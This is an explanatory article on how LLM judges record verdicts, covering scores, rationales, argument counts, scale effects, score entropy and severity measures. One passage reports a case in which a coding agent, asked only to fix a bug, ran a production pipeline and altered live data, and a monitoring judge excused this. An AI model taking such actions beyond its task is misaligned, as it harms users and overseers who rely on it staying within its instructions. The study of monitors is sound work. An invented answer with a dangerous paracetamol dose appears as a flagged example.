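# Scores, written rationales and argument counts as measures of a language model's judgement

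## What are the three ways to record a model's judgement?

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate how good, true or dangerous a text, action, plan or claim is. Its verdict can take three forms. An *overall score* is one number for the whole item, such as 7 out of 10. A *written rationale* is a prose argument for the verdict. An *argument count* compares the number of points for the item with the number against it. The same model's verdict on the same item can be favourable in one form and harshly critical in another.

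The practice's usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Such requests have no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when many different answers would be good. So the researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two answers was better. Its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

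Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general scheme as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item and C is everything that surrounds it, such as the instructions. The ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, and the model P generates the evaluation E, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula conveys little, but it rightly leaves the form of the evaluation to whoever writes C.

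### Grading other work, or being tested

An LLM judge is most often a tool for grading something else. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had a panel of 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models read records of AI coding agents at work and rated the harm in each from 1 to 10. Researchers in these settings are interested in the judge's opinion only as a measurement of what it grades, so they try to reduce its errors.

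Other studies test the model's own judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores.

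In this second kind of work, the way a judgement is recorded can change the result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum and asked who was at fault. They varied the order of verdict and explanation, the place of the instructions in the prompt, and whether the prompt held any instructions at all. Structured versions of the prompt produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three versions did so in just 35.7% of cases. This is a nuisance for a grader but a much more serious problem for a study of what a model thinks is right, because part of the finding comes from the format of the prompt.

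### One answer, three records

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to treat a fever at home. The answer makes three points: rest and drink plenty; see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days; take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every hour. The first two are useful, but the dose is dangerous. Doses should usually be at least four hours apart, and a reader who followed this advice would exceed the usual daily maximum of 4 grams with the fifth dose. The prompts and replies below are also invented.

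| Record | Instruction to the judge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Rate this answer from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Give only the number. | 7 |
| Written rationale | Assess this answer in a few sentences and give your reasons. | The advice on rest, fluids and doctors is sound. The paracetamol dose is far above the safe limit and could cause liver failure. Nobody should follow this answer. |
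| Argument count | List the points for and against this answer, one sentence each. | For: sound advice on rest and fluids; sound advice on when to see a doctor. Against: a dangerous dose. (Count: 2 to 1 in favour.) |

A real judge could give this answer a 7, but might well give it a 2. Each record is defensible: the score reflects that most of the answer is good, the count reflects that two good points outnumber one bad one, and the prose says that nobody should take those tablets. Only the prose records that one fault outweighs everything else. The list of points also included the word "dangerous", but that wording is lost when the points are counted. Severity weights, numbers that make worse flaws count for more, are meant to restore the lost information.

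Prompts used in practice often combine these forms. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10, so a single reply contains both a rationale and a score. A prompt in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) tells the model to give as many short arguments supporting or attacking a claim as it finds valid, and another has it rate its confidence in each one. Those ratings bring the list closer to an argument graph, which is a set of arguments with numerical strengths, linked by support and attack.

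*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) includes a plain count. For each debate, a model wrote one argument from each speaker's standpoint and marked it as for or against a proposed outcome. A method called Speaker Voting tallies the marks and ignores the text. In Text-Judge, an LLM reads the same arguments and then decides. In a direct run, a model gives the outcome without the arguments. This is a neat design because any gap between the Speaker Voting and Text-Judge results must come from what the arguments say or how the LLM weighs them.

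### One item, two items, a rubric

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish three ways to record a model's judgement. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each text in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, it sees two texts together and scores both. In pairwise ranking, it also sees both texts but only names the better one. They ran every pairwise comparison twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a text for its position.

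Suppose a judge compares the fever answer with one dull sentence that recommends rest and gives the right dose. A competent judge picks the dull sentence. It would make the same choice if the fever answer's only fault were a spelling mistake, so a pairwise choice shows which answer is better but not how bad the worse one is. Pairwise judging also requires many comparisons, because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Single grades avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

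*RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that feedback to students and grading against a rubric need a number that means the same thing from one item to the next. Reward modelling, in which one model scores another's outputs during training, needs this too. Where either format would work, the difference in results may be small. Baig and colleagues also showed Fable 5 one proposal at a time, had it score each from 1 to 5, and inferred its preferences from the scores. It reached 58% instead of 60%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 92 pairs.

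A rubric is a set of written criteria for what a judge should look for and how to score it. The prompt in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, then requires written feedback based strictly on those descriptions, followed by a number. If a rubric for health answers reserved the lowest score for advice that could seriously injure the reader, a judge that noticed the dose and followed the rubric could no longer give the fever answer a 7.

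Rubrics can also break the score into parts. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, awards points for each step of a solution, up to a total of 100, and converts the total to the 0–18 scale of German legal grading. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral cases to test how models reason about a dilemma rather than which verdict they reach. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), interest in the format has grown because it helps to train models in fields where answers are otherwise hard to check.

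### Severity is not harshness

The literature uses "severity" for both the seriousness of a mistake and the harshness of a judge, sometimes on the same page. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, uses it in the first sense, scoring factual errors from 0 to 4, with small imprecisions near the bottom and confident invention at the top, so that a wrong date doesn't count as much as a made-up court ruling. Sunkavalli uses it for a judge's systematic tendency to score low. That usage comes from educational testing, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also applies the word to criteria on which it is hard for any summary to score high. Apollo Research has a "severity scale" for the harm an agent did and also describes some models as judging "more severely".

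The remedy is to use two words. Severity is how bad a flaw or its consequences are. Harshness is a judge's tendency to rate everything worse than other judges do, and leniency is the opposite. The dosing error is severe no matter who reads it. A harsh judge might give the fever answer 5 instead of 7, but it would also take two points off a flawless answer. A harsh judge's scores are low on a scale of quality but high on a scale of harm like Apollo Research's, where 10 is a catastrophe.

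### Same order or same numbers

Harshness is also why "the judge agrees with people" can mean two things. Ranking agreement is how similarly two judges order items, whatever numbers they use. Absolute agreement is how close their numbers are. Here are four more health answers, again invented, with scores out of 10.

| Answer | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| X | 7 | 4 | 8 |
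| Y | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The usual measure of ranking agreement is Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order). When no items are tied, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Judge A ranks the items exactly as the people do, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Judge B swaps W with X and Y with Z, so every d is 1 or −1, Σd² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

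Mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the two sets of numbers, favours Judge B instead, at 1 point against 3 for Judge A. The signed bias, which is the same average with the signs left in, is −3 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. So Judge A scores too low but ranks the answers perfectly, while Judge B's scores are right on average but put some neighbouring answers in the wrong order. A is better for picking the best answer, because it picks W where B picks X. B is better for publishing every answer with at least 5 points, because it passes all four, as people would, while A passes only one. Apollo Research makes the same distinction, noting that a ranking is enough to find the worst 50 agent runs, but a rule that sends every score above 8 to review needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

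Judges whose scores correlate about equally well with human marks can still differ widely in harshness. In Sunkavalli's audit, the correlations on the Portuguese essays all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' harshness differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. If there is a pass mark, the choice of judge therefore affects who fails. In the worst case the share of false fails was 56%, and it fell to 10% after a correction against essays that humans had scored. A judge can also rank systems much as humans do and still misjudge one of them badly. In *FindLink* (2026), the judge and the reviewers ranked 12 AI systems almost identically (ρ = 0.928), but one system got 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

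Some judges rank answers poorly and also score them inaccurately. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.258 for the small model LLaMA-3-8B, with a mean absolute error of 27.71 and a signed bias of +23.04. Leniency explains much of that error, but subtracting the bias would not improve the ranking. Comparing ranking agreement with absolute agreement can also show what judges disagree about. If they only used the scale differently, ranking agreement would be high and absolute agreement low. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found the two nearly equal among its three judge models, so where agreement was low, the judges differed over which answers were better.

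### What the number is for, and what the reasons are for

People ask for scores partly because this arithmetic requires numbers. Scores also let them compare a thousand items when no one has time to read about each one. Apollo Research gives two more reasons. A monitor's user can choose the score that triggers an alarm instead of accepting its maker's choice, and a score from 1 to 10 gives a model in training a finer signal than a yes or no. The signal is less fine when scores crowd into a small part of the scale, which is called score compression.

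A written rationale lets people check a model's verdict. In one of Apollo Research's cases, an agent whose only task was to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that are hard to reverse. The reference score for harm was 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave 7 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave 2. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that Sonnet had missed the violation. Its rationale shows that it identified the violation but discounted it because the pipeline had finished without errors on an internal system. Correcting a judge that excuses violations requires different changes from correcting one that overlooks them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) requires its judge to cite evidence from the text and add a sentence or two of rationale, so that people can audit each decision.

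Reasons also help to correct the method. When Baig and colleagues asked for about 100 words of justification, they saw that models with example preferences in the prompt often relied on crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, so they dropped the examples and kept the rubric. All of this assumes that the stated reasons are somehow related to the verdict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that an explanation may be a rationalisation of a verdict the model has already reached.

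Written rationales and separate arguments also make a judgement easier to appeal. A student who receives only a score of 480 out of 1,000 has no stated reason to dispute, whereas one who is told in a rationale that the conclusion is missing can point to it. Separate arguments allow a more specific objection. Han and colleagues mention work on contestability in argument graphs, where the person who objects can dispute how strongly one argument bears on another and have the result recalculated.

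## How much information does a single score carry?

A single score is the easiest verdict to collect. The reply is a few characters long, and a program can store, sort and average scores without interpreting prose. Anyone who has the scores can also move the pass mark later without running the judge again.

Scores are most useful when averaged. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is typically 1.5 points off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If those errors are independent, the average over 400 answers is off by only about 1.5/√400 = 0.075 points. A company could use such averages to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point between two chatbots, even though single scores are far less accurate than that. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as leniency, and a good average can hide a rare but serious mistake.

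In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about a thousand sentences, and compared the results with ratings from panels of 10 or 15 people. On a 1–7 scale, the models' averages differed from people's by 0.11 points, but their scores for individual sentences were off by about half a point. On toxicity, the models' averages were 0.16 points from people's, compared with 0.82 and 1.03 for two widely used classifiers. Combining three models' scores cut the deviation by more than a third. Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most such judges reliable in practice, and that seems right for simple ratings averaged over many items.

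### Counting bits

The bit is the standard unit of information. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a judge gives the score s in a share p(s) of all cases, the entropy of its scores is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and this is the most information, on average, that one of its scores can carry about an item. On a ten-point scale the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which a judge reaches only by using all ten scores equally often. A judge that gives 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 falls far short of that. A 7 or a 9 carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits and an 8 carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so H = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A three-point scale, evenly used, would allow slightly more (1.58). Actual judges fall short of their limit too. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used a 1–5 scale, which allows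 2.32 bits. Their judge's scores had an entropy of 1.56 bits, because 192 of the 298 answers it scored got a 5.

Even the 1.5 bits are only an upper limit, because entropy includes random variation. Suppose the judge scores one half of the answers 7 or 8 at random, with equal probability, and the other half 8 or 9 in the same way. The overall shares are still 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but one of the 1.5 bits is now random variation. The remaining half bit comes from the 7s and 9s, which make up half the scores and show which group an answer belongs to, whereas an 8 could come from either group. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), in which a panel of models scores the harm in medical answers, equates higher entropy with finer discrimination, but that holds only if each model would give the same scores again.

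Repeatability alone is no better as a test. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, notes that a judge that answers "yes" to everything agrees with itself perfectly. Its answers carry zero bits of information. None of the 25 judges in the benchmark was that bad. The lowest entropy for any judge's answers was 0.881 bits, on a task where an even split between two options gives 1 bit.

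More bits don't necessarily make a verdict more useful. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers to instructions that set checkable requirements, such as length and format. A program then counted how many requirements the revised answers met.

| What the model received before revising | Change in requirements met (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only an instruction to revise | +5.9 |
| The judge's score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 |
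| The judge's comments in prose | +5.9 |
| The judge's list of failed requirements | +1.3 |
| A program's correct list of failed requirements | +7.4 |

The score did worse than no report, presumably because it doesn't identify a flaw to repair. The judge's own list did even worse because it often included requirements the answer already met. The most useful report, the program's list, had fewer distinct versions than any other list or comment, so the ranking follows accuracy, not the number of bits. The test covered only 300 answers, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

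### Crowded scores, ties and changed scores

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, examined how 12 judge models use their scales. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Each judge scored the answers one at a time, ten times each, with some randomness in its replies, as is common in ordinary use.

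The scores often changed from one run to the next. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least stable in 40–50%. The scores also clustered near the top of the 1–10 scale. Preferred answers often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong to a judge with nothing to compare them with. This clustering makes the instability matter more, because if good and bad answers are about a point apart, a one-point change on a rerun can erase the difference.

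Single scores also produce ties. The researchers report how often each judge scored the preferred answer higher than the other answer, and how often the score was at least as high. The difference between these two rates is the share of ties, and the remaining cases, where the preferred answer scored lower, are outright errors.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
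|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale helped Llama, which got most of the additional ties it broke right. InternLM got as many wrong as right, so the extra points on the scale only added noise to its scores.

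How tightly scores cluster depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, the GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while the Qwen judges put nearly everything close to 10. Scores can also be compressed at both ends of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when the human mark for an essay rose by one level, the judges' marks rose by only 0.14 to 0.54 of a level, depending on the trait. When one human rater's mark rose by one level, another's rose by 0.44 to 0.54.

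A 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many points as a 1–5 scale, but in one study it gave only two to three times the resolution. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested the longer scale on 15,406 answers with three judges. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. To allow for uneven use, the researchers calculated how many equally used scores would produce the same chance of a tie, which is 1/Σp(s)². This formula gives about 2.7 for the judge with its 7s, 8s and 9s. In the study, it gave 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale.

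Ties matter most when someone wants the single best answer. Two or more answers shared the top score for 40–47% of prompts with 0–100 scores, and for 77–78% with a plain accept or reject. Choosing among the tied answers is then random. However, when Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the answers each format selected, they detected no difference in quality between the resulting models. They caution that their test could have missed small differences.

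A judge model can give two answers the same score even when it can tell which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg also asked it directly which answer was better. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 nearly always made a choice, and 78.5% of its choices matched the labels. Much of the information in the scores was about the prompt, since 74% of their variation was between prompts and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg still accepts that single scores can be adequate for comparing whole models over many prompts.

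### Thirteen scales for one judgement

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed nothing but the scale. GPT-5-mini wrote answers for six benchmarks and then graded the same answers on thirteen scales, some ordinary and some deliberately odd. The prompt asked for one number between a stated minimum and maximum, without describing what the scores meant. To compare the results, the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 range:

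normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests, the average score, normalised to 0–100, was 97.4 on a 0–5 scale and 89.9 on an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Common scales also differed from 0–5, with 0–10 and 0–100 both averaging 93.3. Across all twelve alternatives to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of individual cases moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to a whole number on the 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it explains little of this movement.

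Kim and colleagues then added two writing and chat benchmarks and sorted all eight benchmarks by type. Tasks that call for judgement were less stable, with 19.9% of cases moving by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. The pattern didn't hold for every benchmark. Arena-Hard, at 9.9%, was more stable than a set of competition mathematics problems, at 14.6%.

Part of the explanation is that the judge tends to give particular numbers. On the 0–5 scale it gave full marks in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to use the maximum for a fully correct answer cut the share of cases that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of mathematics questions. On Arena-Hard, where it is much less clear what a fully correct answer would be, the share fell only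 from 97.1% to 71.6%.

The order of the models was far more robust than their scores. When Kim and colleagues graded answers from eight models on six scales, the models finished in the same order every time, on both Arena-Hard and the mathematics questions. Similarly, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found that rewording the prompts changed the scores but left the rankings of solutions correlated above 0.9. A change of scale can therefore preserve a ranking but alter which models pass a fixed threshold. For example, GPT-5-mini's Arena-Hard average passes a threshold of 95 on one scale and falls short on another. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting how many items pass at a range of thresholds, not just the chosen one.

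*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a particular scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measured absolute agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match and falls when one set is higher or more compressed than the other. Agreement between the students and the models was highest on 0–5, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

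This is weak support for a general rule. The 0–10 scale did not fall between the other two, as it should have if the number of points were what mattered. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–100 working best for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for chatbot answers. The students changed scales too, so some of the shift may have come from them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for scales of 0–1 and 0–100 over 1–7 and −3 to 3, although the −3 to 3 scale accounted for much of the gap. For most purposes, keeping one scale throughout and describing what its ends mean is probably more important than finding the ideal length.

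Other details of the prompt can matter as much. When Li, Dou and colleagues listed a rubric's scores in random order, one small judge's correlation with the reference scores on one benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.51, while another judge's rose from 0.43 to 0.51. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a paper on a method for combining several judges, recommends that any published result state at least the score range and how the researchers extracted the score.

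### The expected score

Before a model prints "8", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The printed number is either the likeliest of these or a random draw from them. The expected score uses the probabilities themselves:

1. Ask the judge to reply with a number and nothing else.
2. Read the probability p(s) that it assigns to each score s on the scale.
3. If some of the probability went to other text, divide each p(s) by their total, so that they add up to 1.
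4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results: E = Σ s × p(s).

Here are invented probabilities for two answers.

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.20 |
| Answer B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.45 |

The expected score is 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.2 for A and 0.9 + 2.1 + 4.0 + 0.45 = 7.45 for B. A judge that prints only its most likely score would give both an 8. The expected score puts A ahead because most of the remaining probability is above 8 for A and below 8 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most likely score gives the same result for very different sets of probabilities.

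Expected scores help mainly by breaking ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared them with printed scores on a ten-point scale, where ties were broken at random. Over ten benchmarks of paired answers, expected scores raised the share of correct choices from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1. Correlations with ratings of single answers hardly changed. In *JudgeMoE*, ranking agreement was 0.263 with printed scores, 0.310 with probability-based scores and 0.367 with both, which suggests that the two kinds of score complement each other.

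The method fails if the probabilities are poor. For Qwen3 14B, the same change reduced correct choices from 74% to 64%. On ranking 22 answers to a prompt, its agreement with the reference ranking fell from 0.40 to −0.15, which is worse than a random order. Prometheus, another model trained for judging, didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number, so its probabilities were useless. Girrbach and colleagues got better results from both models by training a small classifier on their internal activations. This raised Qwen3 14B's ranking agreement to 0.46, so its activations contained information about quality that its next-word probabilities didn't reflect.

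When a provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, as some don't, one can run the judge repeatedly and average the scores, as *Judging What We Cannot Solve* did with 64 runs per solution. If a judge would give an answer 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average of ten runs is typically within about 0.2 points of the expected score. Neither method helps much when one score has nearly all the probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this is often the case when the judge reasons before scoring.

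An expected score can't reflect anything the judge failed to detect. If the judge misses a dangerous dose, none of its probabilities account for the danger. A lenient judge's expected scores are as lenient as its printed ones. An expected score is also still one number, so a judge that puts all its probability on 5 gets the same expected score as one that splits it equally between 1 and 9.

### What a middle score means

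A 3 out of 5 is harder to interpret than a 1 or a 5. Suppose a town council asks a judge to rate four proposals from 1 (reject) to 5 (adopt), and all four get a 3.

| Proposal | What lies behind the 3 | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint a footbridge | Balance: a small benefit and a small cost | Decide quickly, since little depends on it |
| Sign a bus contract with no price in it | Uncertainty: the verdict depends on a missing fact | Find out the price |
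| A scanned page that nobody can read | Abstention: the judge had nothing to assess | Send a readable copy |
| Build a flood barrier that protects the town but forces forty families to move | Two strong opposing considerations | Debate it properly |

The same score on a rating scale can mean different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues let their raters use fractions because experts often use in-between values to show how certain they are. A 3.5 could then mean "slightly better than a 3" or "a 3 or a 4, hard to say". When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges used a scale from −3 to 3, they rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to a 1–7 scale. They probably used 0 to mean "neutral", as in "not toxic", although it was the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the error.

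Some judges abstain even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In *JudgeSense*, five judges sometimes answered "unclear" on a task that called for a rating from 1 to 5. A judge that keeps to the required format can only express the same doubt as a number, most naturally one in the middle of the scale. An explicit "cannot judge" option would keep abstentions out of the scores. A question about confidence, like the one Landesberg added when asking GPT-5 to compare two answers, would record much of the uncertainty separately from the score.

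The probabilities the judge gives each possible score can also show when the average is misleading. For the bus contract, the judge might put 0.5 on 1 and 0.5 on 5, depending on the price it assumes, so the average of 3 describes neither outcome. The flood barrier is harder to identify this way. If the judge weighs the town's safety against the forty homes and puts nearly all the probability on 3, the probabilities look the same as those for the footbridge.

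## Does a score hide how severe a flaw is?

A score can hide a severe flaw when merits in the same item offset it. In the fever example, a judge might give 10 to the advice on rest, 10 to the advice on seeing a doctor and 1 to the paracetamol dose. The average is 7, the same as the overall score in the example. A judge that scored the answer by its worst part would give it a 1.

Averaging scores across many items can hide a few severe cases among harmless ones. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions, and a judge scores the errors in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (disastrous). Twenty of chatbot A's answers score 1, five of chatbot B's score 4, and the rest score 0. Both chatbots average 0.2, and B has the lower error rate, at 5% against 20%. But if A gets middle names wrong and B recommends overdoses, A is clearly safer.

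A better judge or rubric can prevent the loss within an item, but the loss across items would remain even if all 200 scores in this example were exactly right.

### Equal error rates, unequal errors

Wang designed ERRORQUAKE to show what an error rate leaves out. An LLM wrote 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, history and finance, and 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered them. Two other models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. If their scores were within a point of each other, the final score was the mean. Otherwise, a third judge also scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three.

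To summarise how severe a model's errors are, Wang borrows a law from seismology. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly the numbers fall:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a depends on the total number of errors, and b is the tail slope. If b is 1, each extra point of severity leaves a tenth as many errors, so 1,000 errors of severity 1 or more would include 100 of at least 2 and 10 of at least 3. If b is 0.5, each extra point leaves about a third as many, so the same 1,000 would include 316 and 100. A lower b therefore means that severe errors make up more of the total. The estimate of b uses only errors at or above a cutoff severity c. If their mean severity is M, then b = 0.434 / (M − c + 0.25), where the 0.25 allows for the half-point steps.

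Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got about 58.6% of the questions wrong but have very different slopes. The table shows their slopes and the number of severe errors per million questions.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Tail slope b | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Errors of severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Errors of severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
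| Errors of severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek did not make severe errors more often than Ministral, although its lower slope means it should have the heavier tail. Each model gave 17 answers of severity 3 out of about 4,000, and Ministral gave many more than DeepSeek at severity 2.5. The slopes differ so much because Wang's method chooses a separate cutoff for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all its errors, from 0.5 up, while Ministral's covers only those from 2.5 up. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both, DeepSeek's slope is about 0.93, calculated from the counts in the table, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.47 to 0.19. With so few severe answers, the remaining gap could easily be chance.

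Other pairs support the general claim better. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, 60.7% and 59.2%, but Llama made three times as many errors of severity 3 or more (9,750 per million against 3,252). When Wang compared such counts directly, they differed significantly in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The paper describes differences of an order of magnitude, but at severity 3 the largest gap between two models whose error rates are within 5 percentage points is about 3.5-fold.

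### Thirty-one pairs or eighty-five

The 21 models form 210 pairs. Using the LLM judges' scores, 31 of those pairs have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that don't overlap. The paper's headline figure is 85 pairs, which Wang attributes to human scoring.

The human ratings that the paper describes can't support this figure, so the figure of 31 is the one to use. Three experts rated 519 answers, about 35 for each of 15 models, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. The sample is also too small to tell any of the models' slopes apart. By Wang's own formula, the standard error of a slope b is at least b/√(n × r), where n is the number of errors above the cutoff and r is the reliability of the ratings, here 0.85. The slopes from human ratings ran from 0.72 to 1.27. Even if all 35 answers had errors above the cutoff, the standard errors for these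 two extremes would be at least 0.13 and 0.23. The 95% interval for the lower slope would reach up to 0.98 and the one for the higher slope down to 0.81, so even these two would overlap. Wang also cites an appendix for a set of 186,521 human-scored answers, but that appendix compares two sizes of the LLM-judged benchmark.

Even the count of 31 pairs depends on how Wang combined the judges' scores. It falls to 7 with only the first judge's scores and rises to 58 with the lower of the two judges' scores. Leaving out any one of the eight fields changes it less, to between 25 and 41. Wang also set pass marks in advance for several further checks and reports the ones that failed.

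| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same order of models by b when the scale has 7 levels, not 9 | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Same order when it has 5 levels | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Same order after correcting for judges that overstate severity | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |
| Errors on easy questions predict which models make most severe errors on hard ones | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
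| Predicted number of severe errors is within a factor of 1.5 | At least 65% of models | 19% |

The failures on scale length matter most to anyone copying the method, because many LLM judges use five-point scales, and on such a scale the slopes rank the models in an almost unrelated order. A plain count of severe errors requires much less of the data than a slope does.

### Equal edits, unequal damage

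The same problem arises in optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into editable text. Its standard measure is the character error rate (CER), the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, give two one-letter errors that count equally. Readers will mentally correct "strategicallv" at once, but if the agency acronym AGFD is printed as ACFD, they have no way to know that anything is wrong.

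Their alternative, semCER, gives each error a severity s between 0 and 1 and adds these up:

CER = q / m, semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m

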